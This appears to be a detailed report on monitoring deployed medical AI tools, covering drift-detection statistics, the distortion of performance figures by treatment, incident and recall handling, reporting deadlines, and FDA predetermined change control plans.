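The limit of 2.9 comes from medical practice. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, describes charts with limits of 2.9 and 4.6, designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death. Rough calculations for the head-scan tool compare using each limit with testing successive batches of 69.

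| Method | Average bleeds between false alarms | Average bleeds before detecting a fall to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at 2.9 | about 550 | about 50 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4.6 | about 3,500 | about 90 |
| Batches of 69, alarm at 12 misses | about 1,700 | about 90 |

With the higher level, the CUSUM detects the fall about as quickly as the batch test but gives half as many false alarms. With the lower level, it detects the fall in under three weeks if experts label every scan, but the hospital has to investigate about two false alarms a year. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than a CUSUM whose designer knows the distributions before and after the change.

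Hospitals rarely know in advance how far performance will fall. These scores are designed for a fall to 0.80, and the total tends to rise only if sensitivity is below about 0.855, which is conveniently close to the floor of 0.85. A hospital that wanted to detect smaller falls would need different scores and more time.

A CUSUM can also allow for difficult cases. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes scores that depend on how likely a bad outcome was for each patient. If the tool normally misses 2% of large bleeds and 30% of tiny ones, the same formula adds 0.79 for missing a large bleed but only 0.49 for missing a tiny one. A run of tiny bleeds is then less likely to cause a false alarm. But patients with tiny bleeds are still at risk when the tool misses them, so the hospital should also keep an unadjusted count of misses.

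Simpler charts work well for figures that can be calculated without labels. On a Shewhart chart, staff compare each new figure with limits set three standard deviations above and below the baseline. The head-scan tool flags about 36 scans a week, so staff would check it if it flagged fewer than 19 or more than 52. This method detects sudden changes but not slow trends. For gradual change, Dolin and colleagues recommend an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent weeks more weight than earlier ones.

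### False alarms, repeated looks and many subgroups

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. A hospital that ran a separate 5% test each month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed. With daily tests, a false alarm within a year is almost certain, as Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*. The same problem arises if staff keep adding cases to one test and check the result each time, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to cross the test's threshold.

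The limits in the head injury study can mislead because their stated error rates apply to a single test that stops once it reaches a decision. The study links a limit of 2.9 to an error rate of 5% and a limit of 4.6 to one of 1%, but a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm at either limit. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes two better ways to choose the limit. A hospital can set the average time between false alarms, for example five years, or cap the chance of any false alarm within a fixed period.

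Raising the alarm level usually reduces the number of detections. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a simulation with clinical risk models for 16 diseases and 48 runs at each alarm level. When the level doubled from four standard deviations to eight, false alarms fell from 59 to 11, while runs with a detected deterioration fell only from 41 to 38. Among the detected cases, the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. That is a good trade-off in this simulation, but a hospital with rarer cases or a smaller deterioration might lose more detections.

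Testing subgroups separately makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests 20 groups of patients at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the error rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each group. But each group then needs 139 labelled bleeds instead of 69 to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.80. Collecting that many from the hospital's old scanner would take almost 17 months.

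One alternative is to limit the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits a hospital that monitors hundreds of figures and can check each alarm with little effort. Another is to run a chart for each group and raise an alarm when the highest one crosses a common level. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine such a chart in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* and note that it can detect a problem confined to one group sooner than an overall average would, but only if the groups chosen in advance overlap with the affected patients.

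### Guarantees that hold at any stopping time

Recent methods let staff check the results as often as they like without increasing the chance of a false alarm. They work like a bet in which a gambler starts with $1 and wagers that the tool's sensitivity has fallen below 0.90. Each miss doubles the money and each hit multiplies it by 8/9. If sensitivity is exactly 0.90, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

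A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a one in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long they play. This result is called Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore update the total after every bleed and raise the alarm at $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the tool's life. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

The CUSUM scores are the logarithms of the same multipliers, but the CUSUM never falls below zero, which is like topping the gambler up to $1 whenever they have less. After the ten bleeds in the example, the gambler would have $17.76, not quite enough for an alarm, although the CUSUM had already passed 2.9.

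The difference grows after a long period of good performance. After 100 bleeds with ten misses, the gambler has about three cents left. If sensitivity then fell to 0.80, the gambler would need about 150 bleeds on average to reach $20, compared with about 50 for the CUSUM with a level of 2.9. Farran reduces this delay by dividing the initial money among bets that begin at different times, so that some is left when the change comes. Later bets get less money, so they need stronger evidence.

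Farran's method monitors calibration. In simulations it detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data. It raises an alarm only when calibration changes, so it would not detect a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the number of expert labels needed by combining a few of them with many labels that another model generates. Suppose the deployed model's error rate is 12% when measured against the generated labels on a large set of scans without expert labels. On a small set that experts have also labelled, its error rate is 11% against the generated labels and 14% against the experts' labels. Adding this three-point difference to the 12% gives an estimated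 error rate of 15%. Poor generated labels make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the scans the experts labelled are representative.

The alarm goes off when the error rate is almost certainly above the baseline plus a tolerated margin. It can be slow to detect later deterioration because it uses the average error rate since launch. Suppose a tool misses 10% of bleeds for a year and 20% from then on. The average would take another 12 months to reach 15%, even if the hospital knew every correct answer. The hospital could restart the calculation every few months, but the guarantee would then apply to each restart separately.

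*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with a similar monitor. The monitor's guarantee is only approximate, and each batch must contain enough expert labels for the approximation to hold.

An expert looking for failures may also want to choose the next case based on the last one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The null hypothesis is that the system performs acceptably in every sufficiently large group of patients, and the auditor bets against the system in whichever group its performance looks weakest. The researchers sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. As with any targeted sample, the results cannot show average performance. If a weak auditor finds no failures, that is poor evidence that none exist.

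For routine monitoring, a CUSUM is usually better if staff can investigate an occasional false alarm, because it detects problems sooner. A lifetime guarantee against false alarms is more useful when a false alarm would have serious consequences, for example if any alarm automatically withdrew the tool from use.

### When treatment changes the outcome

The methods so far assume that the hospital can eventually learn whether a prediction was right. This is reasonable for a head scan, because treatment does not change whether the patient was bleeding when the scan was taken. It is a problem for systems that predict future events, because doctors use the predictions to prevent those events.

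Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 200, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
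| PPV | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 200, or 20% |

The model is as good as before, but its measured sensitivity and PPV have both fallen. If treatment saved three-quarters of the 80 patients, sensitivity would appear to be 50% and PPV 10%. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system that was helping to save dozens of patients.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If staff grew tired of the alerts and stopped responding, 40 more patients would deteriorate, the measured PPV would rise from 20% to 40%, and the model would seem to have improved.

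Acting on a prediction can make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high score and the patient dies, the records will show a correct prediction, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the model's performance from the effect of treatment, but each depends on an assumption the hospital may be unable to check.

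| Remedy | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Use only untreated patients | Treated and untreated patients would have had the same outcomes without treatment |
| Use the control arm of a trial | Control patients do not receive the treatment and resemble current patients |
| Give untreated patients more weight | Patients of every kind sometimes go untreated, and the records contain every relevant reason |
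| Assign predictions at random | In its simplest form, predictions affect all patients in a similar way |

Using only untreated patients fails in the example because all 800 of them are unflagged. Twenty of them deteriorate, so sensitivity would be zero, and PPV could not be calculated without flagged patients. In a real hospital, some flagged patients would go untreated, but often because a doctor thought they were well, so the sample would still be misleading.

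A randomised trial avoids this selection. If a trial randomly assigned half of the 1,000 patients to the control arm, the model would flag about 100 of them, and 40 of these would deteriorate, along with ten unflagged patients. This would give the correct sensitivity of 80% and PPV of 40%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) adds that pausing the treatment for everyone would also work, but that the hospital would have to reassign the staff who provide it. Both options deny some patients a treatment that may help them. A trial's result also gradually goes out of date, because it measures the model's performance only during the trial.

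Control arms are often small, so Chen and colleagues developed a way to evaluate models using the treated arm as well. They use the control patients to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case. They also do a second calculation, which corrects the treated patients' actual outcomes for the estimated effect of treatment, and average the two results. On simulated and real data, this method identified the better of two models more often than using the control arm alone. It still depends on good estimates of risk and treatment effect, which are hard to get from a small trial.

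Weighting can work without a trial if treatment varies enough. Suppose 50 of the 200 flagged patients go untreated for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a staff shortage, and about 20 of the 50 deteriorate. Each flagged patient had a one in four chance of going untreated, so each untreated one counts as four. The weighted total is 80 deteriorations among 200 flagged patients, which gives the correct PPV of 40%. Adding the 20 unflagged cases brings the total to 100, so sensitivity is 80%.

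If doctors withheld treatment from the 50 patients who looked healthiest and only ten of them deteriorated, the weighted total would be 40. The hospital would be back to a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%. Weighting can correct for treatment decisions based on information in the records, but not for those based on a doctor's unrecorded impression. It also fails if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, because there are then no untreated high-risk patients to count. Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate.

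Feng and colleagues, who include FDA scientists, compared several remedies in simulations of a readmission model. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because PPV had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. The best method compared each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment they had received. This requires a model that can predict risk both with and without treatment, and the hospital must still have recorded the reasons for treatment. An alarm may also mean the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

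In the simulations, randomising treatment sped up detection when predictions had become less accurate for the treatment doctors seldom chose, because more patients then received that treatment. It slowed detection when predictions had become less accurate for the usual treatment.

Intervention testing checks only whether predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) explains how to assign predictions at random and compare outcomes between the two groups. If 10% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 5% with one, the paper's formula requires about 213 patients in each group, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 434 in each group. If the alert reduced deterioration only from 10% to 9%, even a 50% chance would require about 6,600 in each group.

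A positive result would show that the hospital needs to correct for treatment, but not how accurate the model is. A negative result could mislead if alerts helped some patients and harmed others. Random alerts are also hard to justify ethically, because some patients in danger would get no warning and some healthy ones would get treatment they did not need. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest running the test before training a model, which at least avoids overriding predictions that staff already rely on.

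A hospital without randomised data should at least record what staff did after each alert and chart the share of flagged patients who received treatment. If PPV falls as that share rises, better care is a plausible explanation. If PPV falls while the share stays the same, the hospital has more reason to suspect the model or a change in its patients. If PPV rises while the share falls, the hospital should find out why staff are responding less often before concluding that the model has improved.

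## Handling incidents, suspension and recalls

When a figure crosses its stop level, or a radiologist finds a large bleed that the tool did not flag, the hospital has to protect patients before it knows what went wrong. The order of the steps matters. A hasty repair can destroy evidence of the fault, while a long investigation with the tool still in use exposes more patients to it. For the imaginary head-scan tool, the hospital could assign the decisions as follows:

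| Step | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Make patients safe | Treat the patient and check the scans still waiting | Radiologist on duty |
| Suspend or restrict | Hide the flags everywhere, or only for the affected scanner | Senior radiologist on duty, then head of radiology |
| Preserve evidence | Block updates and save logs, images, settings and software version | IT lead |
| Find the cause | Test the data feed, model, users and workflow | Head of radiology, with the vendor |
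| Report | Notify the manufacturer and, where required, the authorities | Patient safety manager |
| Look back | Choose which earlier scans to re-read and which patients to contact | Medical director |
| Return to use | Restart, restrict or withdraw the tool | Governance group |

Health Data Management distinguishes three powers that a hospital should assign in a protocol: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart. It suggests testing the protocol with drills. Suspending the system should be easier than restarting it. One radiologist at night should be able to suspend the head-scan tool on suspicion, because a needless suspension does little harm, while a restart can wait until a group has seen the evidence.

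### Working without the tool

When a hospital's AI tool for analysing scans develops a fault, restricting its use is enough only if the fault is clearly limited, for example to scans from one scanner. Otherwise the hospital should suspend the tool everywhere. Staff can hide the tool's flags but let it keep analysing scans, which gives investigators more data.

The worklist should display a warning to staff as soon as the tool is off, because an unflagged scan looks the same whether the tool found nothing or never ran. Radiologists then read scans in order of clinical urgency, and the emergency department phones them about patients who may have a bleed.

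Suspension is harder when a tool has replaced human work. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so a programme that returned to standard reading would have about 79% more reading to do. It would have to find extra radiologists at short notice or postpone appointments. A hospital should plan for suspension before it reduces staffing.

### Finding the cause

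At its expected sensitivity of 0.90, the head-scan tool misses about two bleeds a week, so one missed bleed does not show that it has deteriorated. A cluster of misses, or a failure to catch an obvious bleed, is better evidence of a fault.

Investigators need the original scan, the tool's output, the alert threshold, and the times when the scan arrived and when someone opened it. A vendor that hosts the software may update it overnight, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the old version. Investigators can then rerun the saved scan on that version.

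| Finding | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never received the scan | Data feed | Compare the hospital's scan list with the tool's log |
| The tool misses the bleed again | Model or image | Test benchmark scans and recent scans from other machines |
| The tool flagged the scan, but nobody saw the flag in time | Workflow | Trace the delay between arrival, flag and reading |
| A radiologist saw the flag and dismissed the bleed | User | Ask why, and review other dismissed flags |

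Several causes can combine. For example, a scanner upgrade might make images harder for the model to analyse, while radiologists who trust the tool hurry through the scans it doesn't flag.

### Looking back and returning to use

Suppose the fault began with a scanner upgrade ten days ago. The hospital has done about 550 head scans since then, and the tool left about 500 unflagged. Re-reading those 500 at five minutes each would take an expert about 42 hours. Scans of patients the hospital sent home without treatment should come first, because nobody is watching those patients for symptoms.

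If nobody knows when the fault began, the look-back has to start from the last date with good evidence that the tool worked. If that was a quarterly review three months ago, the expert has about 4,500 scans to re-read, which takes about 380 hours. More frequent monitoring therefore reduces both the number of patients exposed to a failure and the work after it. The medical director should also make sure someone tells patients who may have been harmed, even if the cause is still uncertain.

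Before a restart, the governance group should see an explanation of the fault, a successful test on the scans that revealed it, and results from silent running. A few days without incident are weak evidence because they include few bleeds. If investigators cannot find the cause, the group can keep the tool off or allow limited use with more second readings. Correcting the model itself creates a new version, which needs its own evaluation.

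### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI suspended Epic's first sepsis model because it was producing spurious alerts. The cause was concept drift, as COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

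Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals early in the pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the increase may have been justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average.

As a longer-term correction, Michigan later adopted Epic's second version, which was a different model. The case was not an FDA recall, because a hospital had turned off the software and the FDA had not cleared it as a device.

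### Reporting duties and deadlines

Reporting deadlines generally run from when a hospital or manufacturer learns of an event, so they may have to send a first report before the investigation ends. The US deadlines in the table come from Parts 803 and 806 of the FDA's regulations.

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Hospital | Death, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
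| US | Hospital | Serious injury, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| US | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| US | Manufacturer | Correction or removal of a device to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
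| EU device law (MDR) | Manufacturer | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of an AI medical device | Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

US hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that has caused no death or serious injury. They should still tell the manufacturer, which may have to report it and can look for the same fault elsewhere. The EU's MDR makes manufacturers responsible for reporting, and leaves each country to encourage reports from health professionals and patients.

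The European Commission has proposed extending the MDR's 15-day limit to 30 days, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. Manufacturers should keep to 15 days unless that change becomes law.

For medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act limits reporting to breaches of fundamental-rights law, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. For other high-risk AI systems, it sets a 10-day limit for reporting deaths. After a report, the provider must investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The MDR has a similar rule. Under Article 73, national authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

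Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply to medical devices, but August 2, 2028 seems the better reading. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk is in the part of Chapter III that the 2026 amendment postponed. The European Union's amended text also exempts most systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* instead gives August 2, 2026. That date has some support because the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also points out, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. A cautious manufacturer can prepare to report now at little cost.

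Hospitals' own duty under the Act to inform providers of serious incidents is in Chapter III, so it starts in August 2028. If a hospital cannot reach the provider, it must make the report itself. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

The law firm Hunton notes that the draft guidance also counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions. But the Act requires reports only for serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). If the head-scan tool's sensitivity fell to 0.80 and nobody could identify a harmed patient, Article 73 would probably not require a report.

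### Why AI errors go unreported

The first obstacle is recognising that an AI system contributed to the harm. If the head-scan tool misses a bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the patient's record contains a radiologist's mistaken report. A reviewer may never ask whether the missing flag delayed the reading or made the radiologist less careful. A gradual decline in the tool's performance is even harder to report, because there may be no single event to recognise as a failure.

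Incident report forms suit hardware better than software. The international coding system has 27 top-level categories of device problem, including temperature, contamination, and electrical and mechanical faults, but only one covers all computer software, from ordinary programs to AI. That category's label does not show whether the model, the input or the alert threshold was at fault. A hospital can improve its own incident form by asking which AI tool and version was in use, what it displayed and what the clinician did next.

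The FDA's public MAUDE database contains mandatory reports, for example from manufacturers, and voluntary ones from health professionals and others. In Europe, manufacturers issue field safety notices when they correct or withdraw a product, and national regulators publish these online. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the websites of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no report or notice for 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed reports filed under other names. A hospital therefore cannot treat an empty search result as evidence that a product is safe.

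Clinicians and hospitals can also report AI incidents as they happen to ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit. Its head, Schabacker, said in November 2026 that ECRI had extended its network for reporting medical-device problems to AI and had begun to receive reports. The network could be especially useful for near misses that fall below the legal threshold for reporting, because similar reports from several hospitals may point to a shared fault. A report to ECRI does not replace one that the law requires. Nobody can work out how often a tool fails from voluntary reports, because the number of unreported failures and the number of times hospitals used the tool are unknown.

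### The June 2026 recall study

Ren and colleagues followed every AI device that the FDA authorised from November 1995 to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of these times ran from 263 to 1,092 days. Devices authorised shortly before the study ended had little time to be recalled, so the typical delay may be longer.

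| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Use-related problems were the most common kind, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, followed by software problems (11) and problems with the device's output (10). A device could have more than one kind. Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not establish this, because the codes show which problems were reported for a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it.

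The researchers estimated hazard ratios to separate the influence of different features. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, manufacturers recall devices with a feature at twice the rate of otherwise similar devices without it, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are the same.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
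| European safety notice but no MAUDE report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Use-related problem reported | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Temperature problem reported | 0.45 | 0.03 to 1.26 |

Under the statistical model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying within the credible interval. The intervals are wide because the researchers examined more than 30 variables with only 43 recalls. For use-related problems, the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a tenfold increase.

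Ren and colleagues counted a feature as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its ratio was above 1. If they had required the 95% interval to exclude 1, only the first two features in the table would have qualified. The second feature is partly circular, because a European safety notice may announce the same fault as the US recall.

The lenient criterion also produced some implausible results. Temperature problems appeared to protect against recall, but this estimate rests on only ten devices with such a report. One of the ten was recalled, and that 10% rate is about twice the average.

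The evidence on clinical studies is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. The 1.39 ratio applies to devices with missing information, not to those known to have had no study. For a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software and has no safety reports, the model's estimated chance of recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. This gap is much smaller than the threefold difference in the raw rates. The model adjusts for other device features and deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, so the true effect of a clinical study could be larger or smaller.

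### What recall rates say about safety

Many recalls of "AI devices" probably have nothing to do with AI. The FDA's list includes implants and complete imaging systems as well as standalone software. If a manufacturer recalls a listed scanner because of an electrical fault, that counts as an AI device recall even if the scanner's AI works perfectly. Devices that combine software and hardware made up 26% of the list but 67% of the recalled products, though we can't tell from these figures how many recalls the hardware caused.

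*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices, sorted by the cause that manufacturers gave. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109, delayed or lost function for 44, and physical or biochemical hazards for 27. The first group is the most likely to include AI failures, but a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error.

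A high recall rate can mean that products are faulty or that people are good at finding faults. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Alternatively, the companies' products may have more users, who find more faults. A recall rate per device cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not account for how many patients each device served.

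Recalls also differ in seriousness. In the United States, a recall can be a correction that leaves the device in use, such as a software fix, so a count of recalls is not a count of withdrawn products or injured patients. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, although some of these may have fixed safety faults. Recall counts also miss failures that are fixed locally, as when the Dublin hospital and its vendor corrected the feed to the clot-detection tool without needing a recall.

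In Lee and colleagues' data, 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, so a hospital that buys a newly cleared product has reason to monitor it more closely at first. Since 59% of the recall events were still unresolved when the study ended, the hospital should also ask the vendor whether any correction is outstanding. It should request a list of all safety-related updates too, including those the vendor did not call recalls.

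## Updating a deployed system

If a tool's performance has declined and the cause is neither its data feed nor how staff use it, the hospital and the manufacturer can correct the tool in five ways. The table lists them, starting with the least intrusive.

| Change | What it corrects | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many false alarms, or too many missed cases | Both error rates at the new threshold, on recent local patients |
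| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Predicted and observed risks in patients not used for the correction, overall and by subgroup |
| Retrain | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | A comparison with the old version on unseen cases, then silent running |
| Replace | The wrong inputs, design or target | The full evaluation that any new product needs |
| Retire | A tool that no correction can keep within its limits | A tested plan for working without it |

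A higher threshold would give the head-scan tool fewer false alarms but more missed bleeds, and a lower one would do the reverse.

Recalibration converts each old risk into a new one, usually with this formula:

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the analyst estimates a and b from recent patients. If the share of patients with a condition falls from 10% to 5% and nothing else changes, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.47. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%, and one of 60% becomes 42%. The patients stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. But a doctor who treats everyone above 15% would no longer treat a patient whose predicted risk fell from 20% to 11%, so the hospital should check how the correction affects decisions.

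Retraining fits the model again on newer data. It needs many more verified outcomes and can introduce new errors, but it may be the only way to keep a model when its target has changed. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016. Models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one, and retraining them requires new labels as well as data from new patients.

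There is little evidence on how these corrections work in live use. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that researchers have developed and tested recalibration and retraining methods mainly in research databases, where no clinician was acting on the predictions.

### Predetermined change control plans

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers change a device without a new submission if the FDA has authorised the change in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device.

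The current advice on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It replaced an edition from December 2024. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). The three parts of a plan stayed the same, as a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, shows. The FDA's 2024 edition explains them in detail:

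1. Description of modifications. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from more scanners. It states how often it expects to make them, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. Modification protocol. The manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It keeps the test data away from the developers and fixes the pass marks in advance. If a change fails for a reason that the manufacturer cannot resolve, it records the failure and does not release the change.
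3. Impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change a device's intended use, for example by turning a skin-lesion tool for doctors into an app for patients, and can seldom use one to change the patients or conditions for which the device is indicated. A planned change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for example by using a different reference standard to decide which answers are correct. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

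### The intensive care alarm

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. The guidance uses letters for the values, so the numbers here are invented: an original sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points.

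The manufacturer runs both versions on recordings of 400 episodes of instability. The original detects 360 and the retrained version 356. The retrained version detects 10 episodes that the original missed, but misses 14 that the original detected. Its sensitivity is one percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 points lower to 1.4 points higher. This rules out a fall of five points, so the retrained version passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the labelling, inform users and release the retrained version without another submission.

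Using the same recordings for both versions makes the test more precise. If the manufacturer had tested each version on a different set of 400 episodes and found the same two sensitivities, the interval would have run from 5.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher, and the update would have failed.

Measuring the margin from the original version also limits the total loss across successive updates. If each of five updates lowered sensitivity by two points and the manufacturer compared each one only with its predecessor, all five could pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the version it would replace, which also shows whether an update has undone an earlier improvement.

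In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot add this claim under the plan, which has no method for testing such predictions.

### How many devices have a plan, and how users find out

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Manufacturers can still change the other devices by filing a new submission, or without one if the change is minor. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and suspect there are unidentified barriers to their use.

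The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. 74% of the plans described a way to notify users. Of these, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. More than half used at least two methods. A hospital should ask for direct notice, since few radiologists will reread a manual to check for changes.

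The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change at the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Why retraining can do harm

Records collected after launch reflect the treatment that the model prompted, so a model retrained on them will rate flagged patients as low risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, treatment reduced the share of flagged patients who deteriorated from 40% to 20%. A retrained model would therefore estimate similar patients' risk at 20%. If staff treated only patients with an estimated risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40% would deteriorate again.

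*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates this sequence. Outcomes improved when the first model went into use and worsened after naive retraining. The paper uses the term "retraining effect" for the change in average outcome when a new model replaces the old one. An ordinary accuracy test does not measure this effect. On recent records, the retrained model would seem better calibrated than the old one, because it predicts 20% and 20% of the patients deteriorated. Recalibrating the old model on the same records would worsen outcomes in the same way.

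Retraining can also harm the head-scan tool. If the manufacturer takes its training labels from radiologists who saw the tool's flags, the new model will learn to repeat any false alarms they accepted.

### Causal correction

One remedy is to estimate the risk each patient would have had if the tool had not been in use. To do this, Boeken and colleagues first use current records to estimate how outcomes depend on a patient's characteristics and treatment. They then apply those estimates to the treatment that similar patients received when doctors had no tool.

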